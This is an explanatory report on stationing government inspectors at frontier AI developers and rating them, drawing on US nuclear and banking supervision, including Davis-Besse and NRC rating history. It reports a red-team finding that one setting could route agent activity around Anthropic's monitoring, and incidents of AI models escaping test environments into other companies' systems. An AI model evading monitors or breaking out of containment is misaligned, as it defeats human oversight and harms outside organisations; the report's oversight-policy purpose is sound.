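# On-site government inspectors and safety ratings for frontier AI developers

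## The proposal to station inspectors at AI developers and grade their safety

In a few industries, governments station inspectors at the companies they oversee. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors with permanent offices at nuclear power plants, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which oversees national banks, stations examiners at the largest ones. Both agencies also rate the companies they oversee at regular intervals, and a company with a poor rating can expect closer attention. Several writers on AI policy want governments to oversee frontier developers in a similar way. These are companies that train AI models at or near the most capable level in existence, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

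The nuclear and banking regimes combine resident inspectors with periodic ratings. A resident inspector is a government employee based at the site of the company they oversee. An inspector who finds a deficiency can formally record it as a finding, to which the company must respond. A component rating scores one area of performance, such as security, while a composite rating is the regulator's overall score based on several areas.

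Resident inspectors and safety grades can each exist without the other. Food officers in England visit a restaurant, give it a hygiene score and leave, and private organisations already grade AI companies without having anyone inside them. Inspectors can also record findings for years without anyone combining them into a grade. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case from March 2026, in which a staff member of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. The exercise found several previously unknown vulnerabilities but did not produce a grade. METR's employee was an embedded evaluator, an outside and usually private assessor who works inside an AI company with access close to an employee's. Unlike a resident inspector, whom the company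 would have to admit by law, an embedded evaluator is there at the company's invitation.

Most outside scrutiny of AI companies has taken other forms, which are easy to confuse with these two.

| Instrument | What it covers | When | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model test | One model | Usually before release | Results for that model |
| Audit | Compliance with a written standard | At set intervals, often yearly | An auditor's report |
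| Licence | One activity, such as training or releasing a model | Before the activity begins | Permission or refusal |
| Resident inspector | The company's daily practice, unreleased models included | Continuously | Findings |
| Rating | The company's performance in several areas | Periodically | A score that allows comparison |

Of these, the model test is the most familiar in AI. Evaluators usually run it through an API, which lets them send requests to the model from outside. Testing a model doesn't necessarily come with the power to stop its release. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), reviewing one framework for federal AI law, noted that the government's testing body could not block deployment, and that developers could release their models anyway if the body missed its deadline. Licensing is designed to include that power. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for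 AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a "release gate" at which regulators would use independent tests to decide whether a high-risk model may be released.

Tests and release gates apply to individual models. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that statutes should cover large AI developers instead of particular models or uses. Resident inspectors and ratings fit this approach because both concern how a company behaves between one model and the next.

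### Wills's case for supervision

Early proposals dealt mainly with giving regulators information about developers. Anderljung and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, called for standards for frontier developers and for registration and reporting requirements. But a regulator who relies on reports learns only what developers are required to report. Peter Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, goes further and argues for supervision modeled on banking, in which officials can demand non-public information and have discretion over how to act on it.

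Supervisors can use their power over information to read internal documents and risk assessments, interview employees at any level, sit in on meetings and ask for more data when something puzzles them. They also have discretion to offer informal advice, require a change in practice, delay a product or start formal enforcement. They can begin gently because the harsher steps remain available. Wills thinks companies will cooperate partly because supervisors can treat them more leniently if they are candid.

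The proposal needs officials to have both information about developers and the discretion to act on it. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, objected to a plan for federal review of new models, arguing that review without consequences is not meaningful oversight. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, finds the same gap in bank regulation before the 2008 crisis, when discovering a risk did not mean acting on it. Officials with discretion but no information do no better, because they have to guess.

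Legislators would forbid developers from certain activities, such as training a frontier model with more than a threshold amount of computing power, unless they submit to supervision. This is a form of licensing, but its main purpose is to give supervisors access to developers. Developers would report regularly on their activities, safety measures and test results, and supervisors would then follow up on any concerns. At first, supervisors might do little more than share good safety practice among developers. If serious risks appeared, they could delay deployments, require modifications or, in extreme cases, revoke licences.

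Without the prohibition, access depends on the company's consent. Ough (2026), in *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?*, described outside evaluation up to September 2026 as limited, precarious and often remote. He was reporting a pledge by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to give evaluators desks, badges and the right to publish key findings. Although it was only a pledge, it went well beyond earlier practice.

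In the full paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* (2025), Wills argues that supervising an industry is justified only when three conditions hold: no other approach can achieve the regulatory objective, the objective matters more than the risks of giving officials discretion, and supervision could achieve it. He concludes that frontier AI meets all three. The first condition is the hardest to establish. One alternative is the independent verification organisation, a private body that the government licenses to check AI developers against a public standard, and there is too little experience with such bodies in AI to say that they would fail.

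### Bennett's refinement, and five conditions

In an essay on the web forum LessWrong, Michael Bennett accepts Wills's case and adds two features. He calls the result "dedicated continuous supervision".

Under continuous supervision, supervisors receive information often and at several levels of detail. Large banks send them reports on internal controls daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly. Supervisors also meet routinely with bank staff, from the board down to specialists, and periodically examine one topic in depth. They first assess whether the bank manages its own risks well, then check the underlying data if a question is important enough or the bank's account looks wrong. An AI supervisor would likewise start with the developer's risk management and could go as far as re-running a safety test whose result looked odd.

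Dedicated supervision means assigning people to one company for long enough that they get to know its technology, habits and key staff. In 2014 the US Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 staff working exclusively on each of the eight largest bank holding companies. Such a team can know its own bank well and still overlook a danger building up across all eight. After 2008, supervisors therefore made more use of horizontal reviews, which examine one question across several companies at once. Mehta wants the equivalent for AI, because reviews of individual models would miss risks building up across several models at once.

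Bennett then asks why this expensive form of supervision developed in nuclear power and finance and, by his account, nowhere else. Only the full combination of measures is unique to those two fields. Wills also counts aviation safety, food and drugs, and environmental protection as supervised fields, and Charnock and colleagues list meat production among the industries with on-site inspection. Bennett warns that a regime may exist for political reasons rather than good ones. With that caveat, he identifies five conditions, three that make dedicated, continuous supervision desirable and two that make it affordable.

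Bennett begins with gaming, in which a company meets the letter of a requirement and ignores its purpose. The more predictable a reporting requirement is, the easier this becomes, and companies find it harder to prepare for officials who may ask for anything. Banks have a long history of gaming. Bennett admits that he does not know which features of an industry encourage it, or whether AI has them, though the money at stake is clearly enough to tempt people. If a test has a deadline, like the one the Institute for Security and Technology criticised, a developer would benefit from a slow tester. There is little evidence that AI developers have gamed rules, if only because they have had few binding rules to game.

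It is easier to show that frontier developers are complex. They are large companies built around a technology that their own engineers only partly understand. During its stay at Anthropic, METR found that changing a single software setting could route an agent's activity around the monitoring system, and called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of the company's infrastructure. An official who only read quarterly reports would have had little chance of finding it.

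The speed condition concerns how fast safety can deteriorate between inspections. Charnock and colleagues describe developers' internal systems as changing continuously, as staff fine-tune models, fit them into new workflows and give them new tools and permissions. Frontier AI meets this condition about as clearly as any industry could. This pace is a problem for ratings, however, because a composite score that a regulator issues once a year may describe a company whose most important systems have since been replaced.

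Bennett mostly assumes, rather than argues, that AI risks are of at least a similar order to those of finance and nuclear power, and Wills concedes that many of them, especially the most serious, are speculative. Someone who rates the risks lower will reach a different conclusion. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, puts low odds on an AI catastrophe and would rather apply existing laws sector by sector. In July 2026, OpenAI models under internal test broke out of their restricted environment and into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Models from Anthropic and Meta have also intruded into other companies' systems. These incidents show that loss of control over a model can injure outsiders, but they did far less damage than a banking collapse would. Wills's answer to the uncertainty is that supervision lets a government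 watch a speculative risk closely without yet writing rigid rules against it.

The last condition is that there are few firms, because dedicated teams are costly. Bennett counts 54 nuclear plants in the United States, eight bank holding companies under the fullest Federal Reserve supervision, and three to six American companies at the AI frontier. The Institute for Security and Technology put the number of frontier developers at roughly five in June 2026. At the Federal Reserve's 2014 staffing levels, five developers would require 75 to 100 supervisors. Fees on the developers could fund this small agency, as is normal in finance. Recruiting the supervisors would be harder. Hatheway reports that nearly 70 per cent of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector.

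The number of developers may not stay small, because capabilities get cheaper to reproduce. Bennett expects that a larger field would need tiers, with full supervision only at the top. American inspectors also cannot enter Chinese companies. In July 2026 the Chinese start-up Moonshot released a model that rivalled more expensive systems from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Eastland and Cook in *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models*. The condition holds for the companies within one government's reach, which are only some of the companies at the frontier.

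### Models that nobody has released

Much of the case for continuous presence is based on how AI companies use models before launching them. Developers use their most capable models to write code, run experiments, and train and monitor other models, which Charnock and colleagues call internal AI use. This can begin well before a launch, and a developer can use a model internally without ever launching it.

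American oversight in 2026 focused on model releases. Eastland and Cook report that export controls led Anthropic to disable two models temporarily in June, and that OpenAI made significant changes at the government's request before releasing another model. Both interventions concerned who outside the company would get a model, and would not have shown officials what the model was doing inside it. The Hugging Face intrusion happened during internal testing, so even a perfect examination at release would have come too late to prevent it.

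Earlier tests would close part of the gap. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* already suggested evaluations during training runs as well as after them. But internal risk also depends on the tasks employees give the model, the credentials it holds, the monitors on it and the people who read the alerts, and a test of an unfinished model leaves these out. A developer could copy these conditions for outside testers, but Charnock and colleagues doubt that the testers could verify the copy or that the developer could keep it current.

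Wills expects supervisors to learn of capabilities that a developer has not announced and to monitor the developer's own use of AI tools. His scheme would need careful drafting to support this, because the powers that Bennett quotes from the full paper, to prohibit, delay, modify or undo, all apply to the "deployment" of a model. If a court read that word as release to customers, supervisors could watch internal use but would have little authority to interrupt it.

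Legislators may have to settle the point soon. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, has proposed a framework under which firms would disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). Although sceptical, Lorica finds it practical in principle to require evaluation of an internal model before a developer uses it to build the next one. He asks who would set the criteria and who would decide that a model is safe enough.

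### Whether the inspector needs a desk there

Bennett regards stationing an official at the company as an operational choice and only the most extreme form of dedicated supervision, so he thinks the picture of an official with an office there is misleading. A nuclear plant is full of pumps and valves that somebody should inspect in person, whereas nearly everything in a bank is a record that a supervisor can read remotely. Even so, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency stations staff at banks, though British regulators tend not to. Bennett expects AI to resemble finance, except that supervisors should examine a model's inner workings on the developer's premises, so that no second copy of the model has to exist elsewhere.

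Charnock and colleagues agree that embedded evaluators could in theory work remotely, but they see more value in having them on site. Remote access to sensitive systems often means sending credentials over the internet, where an attacker may steal them. Evaluators on site can also attend meetings, look into unexpected findings the same day, and compare what the company told them with what they see.

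The two positions are closer than they look. A right to information is very useful even without an inspector on site, but stationing an inspector on site achieves little without it. For the most sensitive material, on-site access is also safer. The record of nuclear inspectors can do more than argument to help settle how much an inspector learns just from being there.

### The missing measure of risk

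AI differs most from the industries that already have resident inspectors in how its risks are measured. Nuclear engineers use core damage frequency, the expected number of core-damaging accidents per reactor per year of operation. If the frequency is one in 10,000, a country with 100 such reactors should expect one core-damaging accident in a century. Banks use value at risk, the loss that a portfolio should exceed only with a stated probability over a stated period. A bank with a one-day value at risk of $10 million at the 99 per cent level expects to lose more than that on about one trading day in a hundred. Both figures can be wrong, sometimes badly, but the regulator and the company agree on what they mean. Bennett concedes that AI has no equivalent. There is no consensus on how to measure a model's safety, let alone on the yearly probability that a developer loses control of one.

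He replies that the gap strengthens the case for flexible supervision. A detailed rule needs a quantity to regulate, and where nobody has agreed on one, he argues, officials who can inspect, ask questions and use their judgment will do better than detailed rules.

This is a good answer for inspectors, who can act on a particular fact, such as a gap in which agents the monitors cover or a promised test that never took place, without estimating the risk of catastrophe. In 2026, however, American officials used a great deal of discretion with no visible standard. ARI (2026) complained that the administration was regularly preventing releases on "unspecified criteria". In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, Dean Ball, a former White House staffer who adds that he is not giving OpenAI's view, wrote that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to win approval.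 He predicted that the answer to every request would be no until a standard existed. By his account the officials also lacked technical staff, so they had discretion without the knowledge that Wills wants to combine with it. The episode is therefore a poor test of supervision, but it does suggest that flexible officials need some written account of what they are looking for.

Bennett's reply gives much less support to ratings. A rating must put different companies on one scale and mean the same next year as it does now, which is hard to do without a shared measure. A regulator could still grade a developer's conduct, since supervisors already look mainly at how a company manages risk. The grade could reflect how much agent activity the developer monitors, whether it runs the tests it has promised, and how quickly it fixes the problems inspectors find. The public could learn from such a grade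 how well a developer is run, but not how dangerous its models are. A composite rating that blurred the two would be worse than no rating, because a careful company with a far more capable model might earn the better grade and still pose the greater risk.

### Objections, and what the cases have to settle

Wills and Bennett raise most of the objections to their own proposal.

- Regulatory capture is a regulator's drift towards serving the interests of the firms it oversees, and Bennett grants that supervision makes it more likely, because supervisors spend their days with company staff and use their discretion largely in secret; the history of bank examiners shows how real the danger is.
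- Leaks become likelier when more people hold a developer's secrets, and supervisors would themselves be a target for hackers.
- Mission creep would set in if legislators handed the agency privacy, discrimination and other questions for which supervision is a poor fit.
- Arbitrary discretion is a danger because officials who decide case by case can treat like companies unlike, and a company may not know how to comply.
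- The burden of strict requirements could slow innovation and, as RAND, a research organisation, warns about security rules for frontier AI, create barriers for small firms.

Bennett defends supervision by arguing that most of its problems, except capture, are common to all regulation. For example, a company that can hide things from a resident team can hide them more easily from an annual auditor. US banking law restricts banks and examiners from disclosing examination reports and ratings, which are known as confidential supervisory information. This secrecy encourages candour but also keeps outsiders from judging the supervisor.

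Argument alone will not settle how much these objections weigh. The industries with long experience of inspectors and ratings, and the AI companies that have begun to admit outsiders, offer evidence on several questions:

- Do resident inspectors find serious problems that scheduled visits and company reports miss, and does anyone act on what they find?
- Does a poor rating make a company change its conduct before an accident, or does the rating fall only afterwards?
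- Can inspectors work beside a company's staff for years without coming to see things as the company does, and which safeguards have helped?
- What happens when a regulator short of experts lets the company's own employees do the inspecting?
- How much have evaluators inside AI companies been able to see, and what could a government demand that they could not?
- Can anyone grade AI developers consistently while the experts still disagree about how to measure the risk?

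## Resident inspectors at US nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses commercial reactors, also stations at least two resident inspectors at every US nuclear plant. According to the NRC, there were about 150 resident inspectors in December 2022, including those at reactor construction sites and fuel factories. The programme has run for almost fifty years, long enough to show what inspectors notice by being on site and what they can overlook.

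### How the programme began

The first resident inspectors were posted before the accident at Three Mile Island. The Union of Concerned Scientists, in *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders*, dates the first postings to June 1974, when the Atomic Energy Commission, predecessor of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), began a trial that ran until October 1976. The NRC adopted the practice in 1977 and assigned 20 inspectors to plants in 1978. It hoped inspectors based at a plant would know more about conditions there, check the work of staff and equipment independently, and help the agency respond to emergencies.

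In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, partly melted down. The accident sped up the programme, although at first it also took people away from it. The NRC had wanted 49 inspectors at resident sites by the end of September 1979 but had only 40, which it blamed, in a staff paper written soon afterwards, on administrative problems and the diversion of staff to the accident. The next target was 157 inspectors at 86 sites within a year, including 135 for the 63 sites with operating reactors, about two at each. By 1981 every operating plant had residents.

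The NRC took about three years from the first regular postings of resident inspectors to reach full coverage. It already had an inspection service and regional offices to draw on, which a new AI agency would not have.

### What a resident does

Resident inspectors spend much of the day observing plant staff at work. They visit the control room, read the operators' logbook, walk through parts of the plant and watch tests and repairs of important equipment. They also talk to employees about safety concerns and receive allegations from them. Each plant records the problems its staff have identified and the repairs they have promised, and residents check whether the repairs fixed the problems. They carry out some inspections at night or on weekends. If there is an accident or a malfunction, the residents give the NRC its first assessment.

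A resident who finds a significant safety problem promptly tells the people running the plant and reports it to NRC management. The agency then considers whether to take enforcement action, so residents can press for a quick repair without having to decide on a penalty for people they see every day.

The NRC sends teams from its regional offices for inspections that need more specialised knowledge. *Better Inspection Management Would Improve Oversight of Operating Nuclear Plants* (1985), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), described residents observing daily operations while regional inspectors carried out specialised inspections. This division was still in place forty years later. Until the changes of 2026, each plant received one large engineering inspection and three narrower ones every four years. The large one took six people and 490 hours, and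 the others took 210 hours each. Engineering inspections are meant to catch design flaws in safety equipment that an inspector could walk past every day without noticing.

Some residents come from the Navy's nuclear programme, others from the nuclear industry or straight from college, and most have degrees in engineering or science. After training, candidates must satisfy a board of at least three people, which tests how they would handle likely situations at a plant. Residents take a refresher course on their site's type of reactor every three years.

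Residents usually live in the communities around their plants, so the NRC has rules to protect their objectivity. It discourages them from social activities that involve plant employees and requires them to disclose any earlier relationships with employees or contractors. They can stay at one plant for no more than seven years. Bank regulators rotate their examiners for similar reasons. The drawback of rotation is that inspectors must leave a plant when they know it best.

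### The right to walk in

The NRC does not have to negotiate this access with each company, because a federal regulation, 10 CFR 50.70, requires companies to provide office space suitable for a full-time inspector. An NRC official must approve the space. The NRC supplies the furniture and communication equipment, according to the version of the regulation that CustomsMobile, a website that republishes federal rules, checked in February 2026.

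The company must also give resident inspectors "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees". Other NRC inspectors have the same right if the agency has identified them as likely to inspect the site. Inspectors must still show identification and follow the same security, radiation and personal safety rules as employees, but the company cannot impose extra hurdles on them. The NRC reworded this provision during drafting, on commenters' advice, to emphasise the comparison with employees.

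Employees and contractors at a power reactor may not tell others on site that an inspector has arrived or is present, unless the inspector asks them to (FindLaw, *Code of Federal Regulations Title 10. Energy § 10.50.70 Inspections*). Most people at a plant will know the resident inspector by sight, but the rule forbids anyone to warn the control room that the inspector is on the way.

An AI law could borrow most of this wording, but it would have to specify which employees serve as the standard, because a developer may let only a few staff handle its most sensitive models.

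### Davis-Besse

The programme's best-known failure came to light in 2002 at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio. The reactor sits inside a thick steel vessel with a removable lid, called the vessel head. Metal tubes called nozzles pass through the head, and the cooling water inside the vessel contains boric acid. The NRC explains that heat and pressure can crack some of the alloys used in the reactor. If the cracks are bad enough, water seeps out of the head and evaporates, leaving behind boric acid that can corrode the steel.

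On 5 March 2002, during repairs to cracked nozzles, workers found a cavity of about 20 to 30 square inches in the reactor vessel head. The acid had eaten through the full 6.63 inches of carbon steel. Only a thin stainless-steel liner, which was not designed for the purpose, held in the reactor's high-pressure cooling water. *Lessons-Learned from Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, an Energy Department summary of the NRC's investigation, attributes the discovery to chance.

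Two years earlier, in 2000, a resident inspector was shown a picture of rust and boric acid on the vessel head while the plant was shut down for refuelling. A 2004 GAO report reproduces the picture. The NRC therefore had an inspector at the plant who had seen evidence of the problem and had a legal right to go almost anywhere, but neither the residents nor the visiting specialists found the cavity before the repair work exposed it.

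A mistaken assumption probably made the deposits look less alarming. The NRC and the industry had known since the early 1990s that boric acid could corrode a vessel head. In 1993 the industry concluded that nozzle leaks were unlikely to cause extensive damage because plants would notice them first, and the NRC agreed. *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation*, an NRC brochure, acknowledges that events at the plant contradicted this conclusion. Residents who shared the assumption could have seen the deposits as something to clean up rather than a sign that the steel underneath was corroding.

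A week after the discovery, the NRC sent a team to the plant. An engineering manager led a senior materials engineer, two senior reactor inspectors and a resident inspector from Davis-Besse. The resident knew the plant, but the agency evidently wanted specialists to work out what had happened to the metal.

Investigators examined the NRC's own conduct as well as that of the plant's operator, FirstEnergy. According to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force* page, a task force made 51 recommendations to the agency, and senior managers endorsed all but two in November 2002. Inspectors also followed FirstEnergy's efforts to improve its safety culture and make it easier for employees to raise concerns. The NRC was not satisfied until 2009 that the company had addressed the organisational problems behind the incident.

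Better access alone would not have prevented this failure, because the resident inspector had already seen rust and acid on the head. Someone had to recognise that the deposits might be a sign of serious corrosion, question the reassuring assumption and insist on a closer look.

### Residents stay while specialist inspections shrink

In 2026 the NRC decided to keep its resident inspectors but sharply reduce inspections. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 had directed the agency to make its oversight more efficient, and in a May 2025 executive order President Trump told it to remove unnecessary burdens on plants. In *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (February 2026), NRC staff proposed cutting routine inspection hours by 38 per cent, which they called the most substantial change since the current system began in 2000. The table gives their estimates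 of annual inspection hours at a typical site.

| Area of inspection | Existing hours | Proposed hours |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reactor safety | 1,145 | 797 |
| Emergency preparedness | 144 | 63 |
| Radiation protection | 115 | 71 |
| Security | 287 | 149 |
| How the plant fixes problems, performance data and events | 327 | 165 |
| Total | 2,018 | 1,245 |

The staff argued that plants had become safer. The yearly number of precursors, which are events or equipment failures that could have formed part of a serious accident, had fallen by about 60 per cent over 25 years. Emergency reactor shutdowns were roughly half as frequent as in the early 2000s. These are better measures than a count of inspectors' findings because they depend less on how hard anyone looks. But past performance cannot show how much of the improvement came from inspection, or how plants will perform with less of it. The staff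 also warned that without large team inspections "some latent issues may be missed", and that the agency might be slower to notice the early causes of declining safety.

They also recommended fewer hours for reviews of boric acid corrosion, which had damaged the Davis-Besse plant, citing survey data and the industry's performance. They left the rest of that inspection procedure largely unchanged.

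The commissioners approved the plan, with some amendments, on 25 March 2026 in the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026). The biggest amendment concerned engineering inspections, which had averaged 280 hours a year under the old programme. The staff had proposed a 175-hour annual inspection instead, but the commissioners decided to hold it only every three years, an average of about 58 hours a year. However, they rejected a proposal to abolish the regular team inspection of how plants identify and fix their own problems. According to Obadina and Siwy's *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R) and Engineering Inspection Procedure Changes*, two people will now carry out this inspection every three years, instead of four people every two years, and they will examine one area instead of four.

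None of these decisions removed a resident post. In *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*, the NRC said that two residents would remain at each operating plant and be its "essential eyes and ears". The revised procedures free up 232 hours of residents' time a year at each site, which NRC staff plan to fill partly with engineering, security and emergency-preparedness inspections that regional specialists used to handle. The commissioners ordered extra training for these tasks. In a vote published by the NRC, one commissioner welcomed the flexibility for the inspectors who best understand each site. That is an advantage, but it does not give a general inspector the expertise of a specialist such as a metallurgist.

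The NRC is also raising the threshold for recording a finding. Under the new criteria, a problem must generally have had some actual effect on the plant or its ability to respond to an emergency. A problem that might only threaten future reliability would normally count as minor. Companies must still correct minor violations, but fewer of them will appear in public inspection reports. The staff expect the new criteria to be more consistent and less subjective. Someone inside the agency formally objected to the new screening process, but the text of the objection is not public. The proposal's sign-off sheet also shows that the official signing for Region III, which includes Davis-Besse, did not concur. The higher threshold creates a risk that slow damage will be treated as minor, because it may have no measurable effect until late in its development.

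Plants will also take over force-on-force exercises, in which a mock attack tests a plant's guards. Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reports that the NRC will stop leading these exercises by 2028 and will observe them instead.

### Staff losses and the dispute over independence

The NRC made these changes while losing many experienced people. GAO found in *Nuclear Power*, published in September 2026, that the agency had lost a net total of about 500 staff between July 2024 and June 2026, mostly through voluntary retirement. At a Senate budget hearing in May 2026, Commissioner Bradley Crowell said 510 people had left in 16 months and only 59 had joined. Many of those leaving were senior experts. FedScoop, which covered the hearing in *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism*, also reported that the White House's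 proposed 2027 budget would cut another 196 full-time posts.

The losses affected the whole agency, of which residents were only a small part. The NRC seems to have given residents some priority. In June 2025, during a hiring freeze, it had advertised just three vacancies, one of them for a senior resident inspector. Congress had given the NRC new powers to hire directly and pay more, but GAO found that the NRC had used neither by July 2026. The NRC had paid 18 people a total of $335,000 in performance bonuses.

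Critics also doubt that the agency is still independent. The White House budget office can now review and approve reactor safety rules, which the NRC used to issue with much more autonomy. *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has* (Nilsen, 2026) quotes Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists as saying that the president's orders had "essentially broken the independence of the NRC". Allison Macfarlane, a former NRC chair, pointed to the 2011 Fukushima nuclear disaster in Japan, which followed years of collusion between regulators and the power company.

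The agency's defenders say the evidence supports the cuts. Jeremy Groom, the acting head of its reactor office, told staff that inspections of security, radiation protection and emergency planning produced few findings because companies now managed these areas well. Stephen Burns, a former commissioner, took a middle position, saying the agency had long debated such reductions and they were not wrong in themselves, but it would have to check whether it had done the right thing. The commissioners have ordered a review, due in December 2028, and the staff can increase inspections again if safety declines significantly.

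The critics' strongest evidence concerns pressure from above the inspectors, which can build gradually through budgets and assignments. They do not claim that anyone has told a resident to drop a finding. In February 2026 the agency announced that it would combine its licensing and inspection teams, partly to speed up decisions (POWER, *NRC Launches Major Reorganization as Licensing Deadlines and Reform Workload Intensify*, 2026). A month later the commissioners asked for a plan to use regional inspectors on licensing work, as the agency's resources shift "from oversight to licensing". These changes could leave fewer people to follow up a resident's concerns, even if the resident remains independent of the plant.

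### What residents catch and what they miss

NRC figures suggest that daily inspection finds serious problems that scheduled visits miss. When staff reviewed a decade of findings, they counted 972 under the procedure for checking how plants identify and fix problems, more than under any other procedure. Twelve were serious enough to rise above the NRC's lowest grade, and none of those came from the special team that visited every two years. Residents and regional inspectors found them during routine work or while following up selected problems. Twelve is a small number, and the figures do not separate residents from their regional colleagues. Routine inspectors also have more chances to find something because they spend more time at the plant, though that extra time is much of what the government pays for when it stations people on site.

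When COVID-19 disrupted inspections in 2020, the number of low-level findings fell to its lowest point in the series, and it rose again as inspections recovered. Findings that came to light by themselves, usually because equipment failed, changed much less than those NRC inspectors had to discover. The number had already been falling since 2015, partly because of new guidance on which problems to record, so the pandemic explains only part of the drop. Still, some problems probably go unrecorded when fewer inspectors are looking.

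Residents are particularly useful for seeing how a plant runs. They can watch whether operators follow procedures and whether promised repairs happen. They also hear from employees, who may find it easier to speak to someone they see every day than to contact an agency in another city. The NRC (2026) sent a formal letter to the nuclear company Holtec after an inspection found a "chilled work environment", the agency's term for a workplace where people are reluctant to raise safety concerns. Residents routinely monitor for such problems, which a company has little reason to mention in its own reports.

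At an AI developer, a resident inspector could similarly see whether staff read the alerts from a monitoring system and whether they postponed a safety test because a launch was close. An inspector can often answer such questions about conduct without being a leading researcher.

Residents are much less reliable when damage develops slowly, out of sight, or in a way that only a specialist would recognise. Seeing the same equipment every day can make a gradual change harder to notice. Davis-Besse combined all three difficulties, and AI has close equivalents. An inspector who watched Anthropic's monitoring system in normal use might never have seen the flaws that METR found by attacking it. Residents at AI developers would therefore need specialists they could call in quickly, with enough authority to investigate even when the company and the regulator both believed a fault was unlikely. The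 NRC's decisions in 2026 suggest that a government under pressure to save money may protect the visible inspectors on site and cut the specialists who support them.

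## How the US nuclear regulator rates plants

A finding describes one fault at one plant. To decide which plants need closer attention, the NRC combines its findings into an overall judgement of each plant. Until 1998, panels of NRC managers graded each plant based on how they read its record. Since 2000, the NRC has used fixed thresholds and a table. Nuclear companies also score each other's plants but keep the scores confidential.

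### Grades by judgement, 1980 to 1998

The NRC started the Systematic Assessment of Licensee Performance in 1980, a year after the Three Mile Island accident. (The licensee is the company that holds a plant's operating licence.) The NRC divided a plant's work into broad areas, such as operations, maintenance and engineering, and graded each one 1 (superior), 2 (good) or 3 (acceptable). Even a 3 meant the plant met the NRC's minimum requirements.

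GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1997) describes how the NRC decided the grades. Resident inspectors reported on their plant about every six weeks. Every 12 to 24 months, a board of two regional managers and one headquarters manager reviewed these reports, enforcement records, performance data and the company's own assessments. The board also visited the site, then sent its recommendations to the head of the regional office.

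No formula converted this evidence into a grade, so the industry called the system subjective. Two boards could interpret similar records differently, and a company could not predict what would change a 2 to a 1. Several inspectors told GAO that they could not easily distinguish a safe plant from an unsafe one, and GAO found that inspectors' views of risk varied because the NRC had never precisely defined safety.

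GAO was more worried that the NRC acted late. The NRC's senior managers met twice a year to identify plants in decline and put the worst on a Watch List, which brought extra inspections and unwelcome publicity. Over 11 years, the list included 41 plants, or 37 per cent of the total. The NRC had known that about half of them were poor performers long before it listed them. It listed Salem, in New Jersey, only after the plant's owner had shut it down. It never listed Cooper, in Nebraska, which closed for nine months in 1994 and 1995 because of failures in its safety systems.

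The NRC often knew about the problems. In its 1995 assessments, it recorded a decline at Salem and strongly criticised a growing backlog of safety concerns at Millstone, in Connecticut. But it trusted the plants' backup systems and their managers' promises. In May 1993, workers at Millstone found a leak in a high-pressure steam line and tried about 30 times over 74 days to repair it with the reactor running. An inspector told GAO that regional managers had overruled the senior resident's recommendation to shut the reactor down. The repairs eventually made the leak so bad that the reactor had to stop. The NRC fined the company $237,500, less than the cost of idling a plant for one day.

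GAO chose Salem, Millstone and Cooper because of their troubled histories, so they were not typical. The NRC replied that the plants' faults had not been serious enough to justify closing them. But the delay is harder to excuse because, according to the NRC's own research, performance data at many plants on the Watch List had worsened significantly one or two years before the NRC listed them. GAO (1999) still called the NRC's oversight "inadequate and slow". By then the NRC had suspended the grades and was designing a replacement.

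### Cornerstones and performance indicators

The replacement, the Reactor Oversight Process, began on 1 April 2000, according to Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). It divides a plant's safety into seven areas called cornerstones:

- preventing events that could start an accident
- keeping emergency equipment ready
- maintaining the barriers that hold in radioactive material
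- preparing for emergencies
- protecting the public from radiation
- protecting workers from radiation
- security

The NRC judges each cornerstone partly from performance indicators, which are figures the companies report every quarter. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2011) counted nearly 20 of them. One is the number of unplanned reactor shutdowns per 7,000 hours of operation. Under the usual thresholds, up to three is green, more than three is white, more than six is yellow and more than 25 is red.

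The NRC gives inspectors' findings the same four colours. It intends each colour to mean roughly the same thing, and to lead to a similar response, whether it comes from an indicator or a finding.

The industry can influence which indicators the NRC chooses. In the 1980s, while developing an earlier set, the NRC dropped a measure of unresolved maintenance work after the industry objected. That measure might have been useful at Millstone, where a former senior resident inspector told GAO he had seen maintenance backlogs grow as performance declined. GAO also learned that the NRC had made no concerted effort to verify the companies' figures.

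### Measuring a fault by the chance of core damage

For faults that affect the reactor, the NRC usually bases the colour on core damage frequency, which engineers estimate with a risk model of the plant. They list the events that could start an accident, such as a burst pipe or a loss of outside power, and estimate how often each occurs. For each event they then work out how likely it is that all the equipment and operator actions that could save the core would fail. In outline:

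core damage frequency = the sum, over all starting events, of (events per year × chance that every safeguard fails)

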